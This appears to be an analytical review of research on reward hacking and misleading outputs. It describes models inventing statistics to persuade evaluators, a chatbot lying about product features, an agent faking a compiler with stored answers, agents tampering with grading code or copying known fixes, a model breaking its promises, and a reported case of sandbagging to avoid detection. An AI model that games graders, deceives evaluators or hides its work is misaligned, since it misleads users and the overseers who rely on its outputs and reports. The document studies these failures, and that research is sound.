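The evaluators' comments suggest how the models persuaded them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version made up plausible statistics and quotations. The trained version was also less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found it hard to read and relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained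 model's typically failed the first.

In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the model's arguments had not become more convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Training on human judgment, by contrast, had mainly raised approval.

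### Did the evaluators become more lenient?

If the evaluators had simply become more lenient, they would have accepted more correct outputs and more wrong ones. Wen and colleagues don't report how often evaluators accepted correct outputs, but their other results determine how that rate changed.

Let A be the share of all outputs that evaluators approve, E the share they misjudge, and p the share that are correct. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and misjudged outputs are either wrong ones that evaluators accepted or right ones that they rejected. Therefore:

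wrong outputs accepted = (A + E − p) / 2
right outputs accepted = (A − E + p) / 2

The same formulas apply to changes in these quantities. Wen and colleagues report that, with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and error by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. Accepted wrong answers therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, and accepted right answers by 0.1. For the other two settings, the table's figures are based on unchanged accuracy. If accuracy actually rose, each point of increase would move half a point from the first column to the second.

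| Setting | Extra wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | Extra right outputs accepted, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 10.8 | −4.8 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 14.4 | 0.0 |

The evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs but almost no more right ones. This is the pattern expected when outputs mislead the evaluator, and leniency alone can't produce it.

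Estimating d' also requires the accuracy before training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put it at about 35% for programming. Out of 100 programs, then, 65 were wrong, and evaluators accepted 29.6% of those, or 19. They misjudged 31 programs in total, so they must also have rejected 12 of the 35 right ones, which gives a correct acceptance rate of 66%. Before training,

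d' = z(0.66) − z(0.30) = 0.40 + 0.54 = 0.94.

After training, evaluators accepted 14 more of the wrong programs, which raises the false acceptance rate to 52%, and about the same number of right ones:

d' = z(0.66) − z(0.52) = 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36.

If the evaluators had kept their original sensitivity and only become lenient enough to accept 52% of incorrect programs, they would have accepted 84% of correct ones.

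For question answering, with a starting accuracy of about 52%, the same method gives a drop in d' from 0.46 to about 0.1 with the general reward model, and from 0.36 to −0.44 with the task-specific one. A negative d' means that wrong answers looked better to the evaluators than right ones. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection even when the answer was right.

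These estimates are rough because they assume bell curves of equal width and apply the false acceptance rate from questions that both versions got wrong to all wrong outputs before training. This method gives a programming rate of 52% after training, compared with the 47.9% that Wen and colleagues measured on the shared questions. With their figure, the final d' would be 0.26, so sensitivity falls steeply either way.

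### What the model and its grader couldn't see

Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating the training run with the general reward model. As in the original, rewards rose and accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues published answered B to 88.5% of questions.

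A possible reason is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, check the shortened stories, and it judged that they lacked enough information to settle 86 to 89% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

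On a question with two options, a model that always gives the same letter is right about half the time, however persuasive its arguments are. Accuracy stayed flat in this experiment because in most cases the model had no way to become more accurate, not because it gave up accuracy for approval.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version in which both the model and the reward model saw the whole story. This required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt so that it distinguished quotations that matched the story from those that didn't. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased.

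The corrected run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another with the new model and prompts but with the stories missing or cut short as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story had contributed. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories alone don't explain the original decline. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, and they didn't test which.

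### How much of the result survives?

The corrected run covers one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. It shows that a reward model with access to the story can push a model toward right answers. It doesn't show how often people would accept the remaining wrong answers, which could have become more convincing even as they became rarer. Suppose the false acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. Users would be better off overall, because evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 instead of 24, but each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

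Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the task-specific setting, but the same objection applies to it, because its reward model wasn't given the story during its own training or the language model's either. The programming result is more robust. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

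Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They hadn't told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They also said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford training on long ones. They said they left out the story to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long article.

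That last point has some merit. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the evaluators had three. But they could look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions the missing stories and presents its training as standard practice. Earlier studies that kept the text from judges gave them other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations or an opponent who argued the other side.

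The human measurements still stand. The trained models persuaded people to accept more wrong answers, even though those people had information that the reward model lacked. So the models learned arguments that persuaded a grader who couldn't check them, and these also persuaded people who could check only a little. The dispute is about how often a real developer would train a model under such conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on user feedback, as in the simulations with exploitable users, has already had this effect in deployed systems. They doubt that the experiment's results generalize well to training on the judgments of paid annotators.

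### Evaluators who learn the outcome too late

Missing information also matters when nobody has made a coding mistake. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, but the customer could learn about the features only by asking. Another language model played the customer and chose which of two conversations it preferred before finding out whether the product was suitable.

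Liang and colleagues measured customers' satisfaction and benefit separately. Benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while average benefit fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

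The proposed remedy is to delay feedback until the simulated customer finds out what happened after the purchase, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. With this delay, satisfaction and benefit rose together. When the chatbot recommended restaurants or courses, immediate feedback also reduced benefit and delayed feedback improved it.

Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which human participants got better outcomes from the chatbots trained with delayed feedback and were more satisfied with them. This supports delayed feedback as a remedy, but it doesn't show that feedback from real customers would have trained the chatbot to lie, because all the training feedback came from a language model.

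### Evaluators who see everything but aren't good enough

Giving the evaluator more information won't always be enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge saw the problem and the full written solution, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and gave a reward equal to the share of votes in favour. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that.

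The model's accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while its reward kept rising. Training on the judge's opinion improved the work at first, and only later produced work that passed without being better. Someone who checked accuracy only at the end of training might conclude that the judge had never been useful.

This experiment also separates changes in the evaluator from changes in the outputs more cleanly than a human study can. The judge was a program that stayed fixed during training, so it can't have become tired or more lenient. Its verdicts still became less and less accurate, because the model's solutions had changed.

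Adding an opponent helped. When the same model, in another role, criticized each solution before the judge voted, accuracy peaked at about 75% and didn't decline afterwards. Training directly on correct answers reached 77%. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the criticisms, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. The judge was an AI, so these results don't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit a person. They are evidence, though, that giving the grader the full text, as in Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, isn't always enough.

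### Did any of these models stop at the threshold?

Most of these experiments can't answer that question because their rewards had no pass mark. The reward models for question answering gave scores, Liang and colleagues used comparisons between conversations, and Kenton and colleagues' judge gave a higher reward for each extra vote. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study applied a threshold, but only after training.

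The programming run is the exception, because passing the two easiest tests earned the full reward. A model that stopped at that threshold would write programs that passed those two tests but failed harder cases it could have solved. But accuracy didn't fall, so there is no sign that the model stopped solving cases it was able to solve.

Wen and colleagues give the share of all tests passed for four pairs of wrong programs, each with one program from before training and one from after. The trained model's program passed fewer tests in two pairs (27% against 58%, and 33% against 58%) and more in the other two (27% against 0%, and 45% against 34%). The researchers chose these examples to illustrate how evaluators were fooled, so the four pairs are weak evidence about the average.

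The flat accuracy is still puzzling under the reweighting model, in which training makes all passing outputs more common in the same proportion. A fully correct program always passes the two easiest tests, so correct programs should have become more common as passing programs did. They barely did, which suggests that training either favoured wrong programs that pass easy tests or did little to raise the pass rate on new problems. The evaluators saw wrong programs pass test after test, which points to the first explanation.

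The run that rewarded only programs passing every test comes closest to testing the effect of moving the threshold. Accuracy rose under this higher standard. The reward for passing two easy tests may have given the model no incentive to do better, or the stricter reward may have been more informative and so taught it more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train copies of the model with two, ten or all of the tests and count how many tests each program passes. If the copies stop at the threshold, the one trained on ten tests should solve the cases those tests cover and few others. On the remaining tests, it should also do worse than the untrained model's programs that pass the same ten.

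## Do models trained against tests and model graders do only what passes?

Models trained against automated checks often neglect what the checks don't measure. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed their projects' tests. But few experiments show that training made the unmeasured part worse. Where it did get worse, the model had usually found a shortcut that the check didn't catch or lost a habit that the check didn't reward. There is much less evidence of models doing as little as they could to pass.

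### What maintainers turn down

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A coding agent writes a change to fix a problem, and an automated grader counts the problem as solved if the change passes a set of tests. In a March 2026 study, four maintainers (the people who decide what a project accepts) from three of these projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes by five language models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers judged each change as they would a real contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

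Some rejections would reflect personal taste, or standards that had shifted since the problem first came up. To measure this, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of them. The study divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

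The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the problem at all. If a change passes the tests without fixing the problem, that is a false acceptance, because the tests are meant to catch it. A verbose fix that passes is a different kind of failure, since the tests weren't designed to measure style.

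The study doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. They reviewed code from only three of the collection's twelve projects, and the newest model included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

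A gap like this shows that the unmeasured parts of quality lag behind the measured part, not that they are declining. Code that passes the tests mostly got better between model generations. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's remaining failures were only in code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The earlier step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet was more mixed, because many more changes satisfied both the tests and the maintainers, but more also passed the tests without fixing the problem.

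The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. That difference is uncertain, because its standard error is more than half its size. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Comparing model generations also can't isolate the effect of training against tests, because developers change many things between models and may also train on code quality.

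### What happens to a habit that earns nothing

Experiments that control the reward can show what happens to a behaviour that the check ignores. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where models stopped using the requested box, the lenient checker read the number in the box or, if there was no box, the last number in the response. A strict checker accepted only boxed answers. Singh and colleagues scored the models with both and counted a model as drifting when its lenient score was more than 10 percentage points above its strict one.

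One run of Qwen3-4B finished with 81.4% accuracy under the lenient checker and 0.4% under the strict one. Ordinary runs of the same model also levelled off at about 81% under the lenient checker, so this run had stopped using the box without getting worse at mathematics.

That run did not reward brevity, but in some early runs Singh and colleagues added a reward for correct answers that were shorter than the other correct answers to the same problem. On one model, Qwen3-1.7B, drift appeared only in those runs, at 5 of the model's 3,717 evaluations. Leaving out the box saves a few symbols, so the length reward slightly favored dropping it. Elsewhere the drift had no such explanation, but faster training made it more common. Qwen3-0.6B drifted at 1 of 408 evaluations with the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, and at 49 of 408 with twice that rate.

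When Singh and colleagues retrained the drifting configurations with the strict checker as the reward, none of 2,196 evaluations showed drift. The strict checker did not reduce accuracy. In long runs of Qwen3-0.6B, it raised accuracy on the lenient measure by 2.3 points, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 36% to 24%.

Raising the threshold therefore changed the behaviour, as we would expect if training had been stopping at the old threshold. But most runs under the lenient checker kept using the box, which that checker neither rewarded nor penalized.

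Sullivan and Koller describe the same lack of protection in their proof about a model's reasoning. They measure language drift as the KL divergence of the model's output from human language, averaged over prompts. Suppose there are only two ways to write out the reasoning, plain and garbled, and the model reaches the right answer 80% of the time with either. Its expected reward is 0.8 however often it uses each. If people write plainly 99% of the time and the model does so 1% of the time, the model has drifted by

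0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.5.

If the model writes plainly one time in a million, the reward is still 0.8, but the figure is 13.6 and has no upper limit.

Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, limits the model's drift to some finite amount. The training penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a model that almost never writes plainly would incur a large penalty on every plain example.

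Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. A model gets the highest possible reward by giving only the most likely answer to each question. By their measure, such a model is infinitely far from people, who sometimes give other answers. This drift can come entirely from the answers while the reasoning stays readable, so the theorem doesn't imply that high reward makes reasoning unreadable. They acknowledge that it also doesn't establish how much drift is needed to reach a reward that is acceptable in practice.

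In their experiments, drift arose when a model had to learn something that training couldn't simply draw out of the base model. Separate runs from the same model and dataset developed different habits, as one would expect if the reward didn't depend on the text. If the reward had favoured whatever text was easiest to produce, the runs should have drifted in similar directions.

### Tests the agent can see and tests it can't

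A large program has far more unmeasured features than a boxed answer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much of a program's apparent quality disappears under tests that the agent has never seen. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, a coding agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combined those features, as the specification said users would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

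gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A search program ran the agent repeatedly. In two of its three versions, it favoured whichever attempt had passed the largest number of visible tests. No training took place, so the optimizer was the combination of agent and search.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and tended to grow with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the reference solution's length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and some widened it.

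Three programs show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored results | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |

The lookup table misled the evaluator. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs. Its 2,900-line "compiler" recognized each test and returned the stored result. An earlier attempt was a real compiler, but the search program passed over it because the lookup table did better on the visible tests.

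Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs, although they call the whole gap reward hacking. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. An agent doing its best could leave such a gap. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them passes only 86% of the time. More capable models also had smaller gaps, which suggests that a lack of skill explains part of the gap.

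Raising the threshold is a better way to test whether a model stops at it. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together, but didn't until a visible test required it. On a compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Ability, rather than incentive, seems to have been the limit on those tasks. The database result is what we would expect if the agent had been stopping at the threshold, but it is one task among several with mixed results.

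A program that passes all the hidden tests may still have faults that neither set covers, so the gap can understate how much quality is missing.

### When passing replaces solving

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training coding agents against tests. The tasks came from real projects, so a fix for each problem already existed, and an agent could earn the reward by finding that fix instead of solving the problem. The team had deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it, but some agents still found existing fixes.

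Agents using one model retrieved material from the existing solution in 4% of attempts. These attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the grading code passed only 41% of the time. Agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, so the lower rate doesn't show that tampering reduces the chance of passing. Training is still more likely to reinforce looking up the solution, because those attempts pass more often.

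Badly written tasks can add to this pressure. The team found tests that checked something unrelated to the instructions, and others that required an exact copy of a spelling mistake in the original output. An agent that follows the instructions on such a task fails unless it finds the original fix. Removing tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

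To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt, including commands, web requests and edited files. It reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original fix. A separate agent regularly reviewed new attempts to find other shortcuts for the monitor to watch for. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

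| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Counting only solutions without a flagged shortcut, the agent trained without the monitor solved a third fewer problems than the one trained with it. But its pass rate was almost 8 points higher, so someone who saw only the pass rate would choose it.

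The training curves show that, late in the run without the monitor, the share of problems the agent solved without a flagged shortcut fell sharply, while its overall pass rate could stay high. The agent was doing less of its own work, but its code wasn't necessarily worse, since a fix copied from the project's developers may be better than anything the agent would have written. The comparison between runs with and without the monitor also depends on the monitor itself, which supplied both the penalty in training and the measure of success. Any shortcut the monitor can't recognize counts as honest work, and training with the monitor would favour those shortcuts.

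### Does the model aim at the grader?

Training can strengthen a particular shortcut without teaching the model anything about graders. It can also teach the model to infer what the grader will accept. Such a model could find a threshold it never encountered in training and adjust when the threshold moved.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run, for this tendency. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

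They gave the models false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use a given style:

rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it.

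A positive difference means that the model favors what the grader rewards. Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have been enough, because a model that tries to please users might treat whatever the grader rewards as what users like.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On the three other evaluations, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training had apparently not fully removed that preference.

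Over the o3 training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The trend is an average across 14 coding evaluations and was weak or mixed on some. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

Another experiment tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its work. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which accounts for rates near 0 or 1 having little room to change.

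| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the large effect came from the documents in which honesty paid, which made the model keep its word. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a task about falsifying reports.

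Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. On one coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to exploit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

These experiments show that a model can learn to track what the grader accepts, which would help it find a threshold and stop there. They don't show models doing the minimum, because nothing in them discouraged better work. Højmark and colleagues also cite a rare case, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, of a model that deliberately lowered the quality of its work. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It apparently did this to avoid detection, not to save effort.

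Agents can also learn about a threshold without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes agents that received programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. Among agents in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. The experimenters traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

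Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to deter them. It should have deterred them if they were only learning where the threshold was, so some of the effect must be imitation.

### Can a grader tell good work from excellent work?

An alternative to a pass/fail reward is a rubric, which lists criteria for a judge, usually another model, to apply to each output. A rubric can give partial credit, so it doesn't need a single pass mark, but like other graded scores it has a maximum.

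Excellent work can get the same score as good work because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves out what makes the work excellent. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a better judge fixes only the first problem. If a rubric for code omits readability, even a perfect judge will give a tangled solution and a clear one the same score.

The Qwen team tested rubrics on web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. A typical rubric had about 26 criteria, covering things such as function, appearance and ease of use. A model judge saw the code and screenshots. Its ranking of the eight models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on which model was the judge. But on individual comparisons between pages, it agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time. A coin flip would do better if every comparison had a winner, so ties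 probably explain many of the disagreements.

A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single pair of pages, because its errors can average out over hundreds of tasks. Those errors matter more in training, which rewards individual outputs. If the judge scores two pages equally when people prefer one, training on its scores doesn't favor the better page. The published figures don't show whether the judge disagreed with people mostly about the best pages, as it would if it had particular trouble telling good pages from excellent ones.

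Telling the judge to be stricter lowered the scores and spread them out, but it left the ranking of the models unchanged and improved agreement on individual comparisons by only one or two points. In signal detection terms, strictness mostly moved the criterion and did little to improve sensitivity.

Giving the judge more informative evidence worked better. When the team used judges that saw only code and screenshots as the training reward, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. Such a judge also can't check whether a menu opens when clicked. The team therefore built an interactive judge. A model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge scores recordings of the results along with the code. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and code length stayed stable.

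The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts at each task, then trained a model on the chosen attempts. This requires the judge to tell good attempts from better ones. The model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84, and its score on an automated benchmark from 1,509 to 1,545. The team didn't report results for the same selection by a judge without a browser, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from finer judgment.

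A finer score can also help when the only question is whether an answer is right. One method rewards a model according to the average probability it gives the tokens of the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 for this score, measured against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave verdicts and 0.61 for a fixed set of rules. But the score gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference, and it was tested on whether answers were correct, not on how good they were.

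People may not supply the missing information either. *The Verification Horizon* also analyses conversations between professional software engineers and a coding assistant. A model classified 20% of the engineers' messages after the opening request as negative feedback, 3.5% as positive and the rest as neutral. When the assistant's work was good enough, the engineers typically moved on to the next request without comment. Feedback like this helps identify work that falls short, but gives little information about how far the rest exceeds the threshold.

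Some benchmarks now measure more of what ordinary tests leave out. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks differ from those in the March study, so we can't tell from this score whether code quality has caught up with test results since 2025.

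## Does the evaluator's own threshold move?

An evaluator's threshold moves, partly because the quality of what they have recently seen changes. When faults become rare, people searching for them miss a larger share, so a reviewer in that position becomes more lenient. In other tasks, people respond to the same change by objecting to cases they used to accept. Which way the threshold moves seems to depend largely on whether people find out if their answers were right. A model grader's threshold can also move with its prompt wording, settings or model version.

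### Rare faults are easier to miss

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target among other objects, and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment, from 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments used simulated airport X-rays. WBUR (2011) reports an example from one of Wolfe's talks, in which a typical participant would miss about four of 20 bags with weapons in a stack of 40, but eight or nine of the same 20 in a stack of 1,000.

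Experts make the same kind of error. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

For a code reviewer, the target is a fault. A searcher who becomes reluctant to report targets is therefore like a reviewer who lowers the acceptance threshold. If sensitivity stays the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that the threshold fell by

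z(0.30) − z(0.07) = −0.52 + 1.48 = 0.95 standard deviations.

A reviewer with d' = 2 who made that move would accept 93% of good changes instead of 70%, but would miss 30% of faults instead of 7%. The number of faults that get through can still fall, because there are fewer to miss. In 1,000 changes, missing 7% of 500 faults lets 35 through, while missing 30% of 10 faults lets three through.

Most of the evidence suggests that this is a change of criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets shifted the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change significantly (0.13). These standard deviations describe the variation between measured criteria, so the 1.80 isn't comparable with the 0.95 above. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so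 the average may be too high. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

Some misses have other causes. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity also affects how soon people give up looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A reviewer who stops reading early or loses focus can miss even an obvious fault, and stricter standards wouldn't help much.

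A particular kind of fault can also be rare even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who sees clumsy code every day may still overlook a kind of security hole that turns up once a year.

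### Standards can also widen

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some of the students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had judged not blue at the start. The other students saw a constant share of blue dots, and their judgments did not change.

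The effect looked robust in further studies. It still appeared when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, when they told participants to be consistent and offered a bonus for it, and when the decrease was sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer dots blue.

In the last study, which is the closest to reviewing work, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, as members of an ethics board would. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and describe it as a remedy for itching. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, which means their acceptance threshold had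 risen.

### What decides the direction?

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the disagreement to feedback. They repeated the dot task with and without feedback on whether each answer was right, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants became less willing to call a dot blue with feedback, as in Wolfe's experiments, and more willing without it. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

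Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice different things depending on whether they get feedback. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they report fewer targets. Without it, they notice only that they are saying "blue" less often. They may think they have become too cautious and correct for it.

People widen their standards less reliably than they miss rare targets. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of colours, Lyu and colleagues found that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen their standards. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and cancer cells in which withholding feedback removed the tendency to miss rare targets but did not reliably produce the opposite shift.

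When most incoming work is acceptable, one effect would make a reviewer miss more faults, and the other would make them reject more good work. The table shows how moving the threshold half a standard deviation either way would affect the review of 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, if the reviewer has d' = 2 and starts at k = 1.

| Criterion | Faulty changes accepted | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
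| More lenient (k = 0.5) | 6 | 65 |
| Starting point (k = 1) | 3 | 155 |
| Stricter (k = 1.5) | 1 | 302 |

Real reviewers get some feedback, but it often comes late and covers some errors more than others. Someone whose change was wrongly rejected may complain within the hour, while a fault in an accepted change may surface months later or never. If Lyu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, hearing mainly about wrongful rejections should make reviewers more lenient, though they note that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback still need testing. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback summarized after a block of trials, but all the evidence for that finding came from a single publication.

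Both shifts could happen to the same reviewer. Reviewers eventually get some feedback on the bugs they miss, because programs crash, but they get very little on their judgments of readability, because nobody can prove that a name was unclear. A reviewer of increasingly polished code might therefore miss more of the rare bugs while objecting to smaller and smaller matters of style. This is a guess from the laboratory results, but an audit could check it by scoring the two kinds of objection separately.

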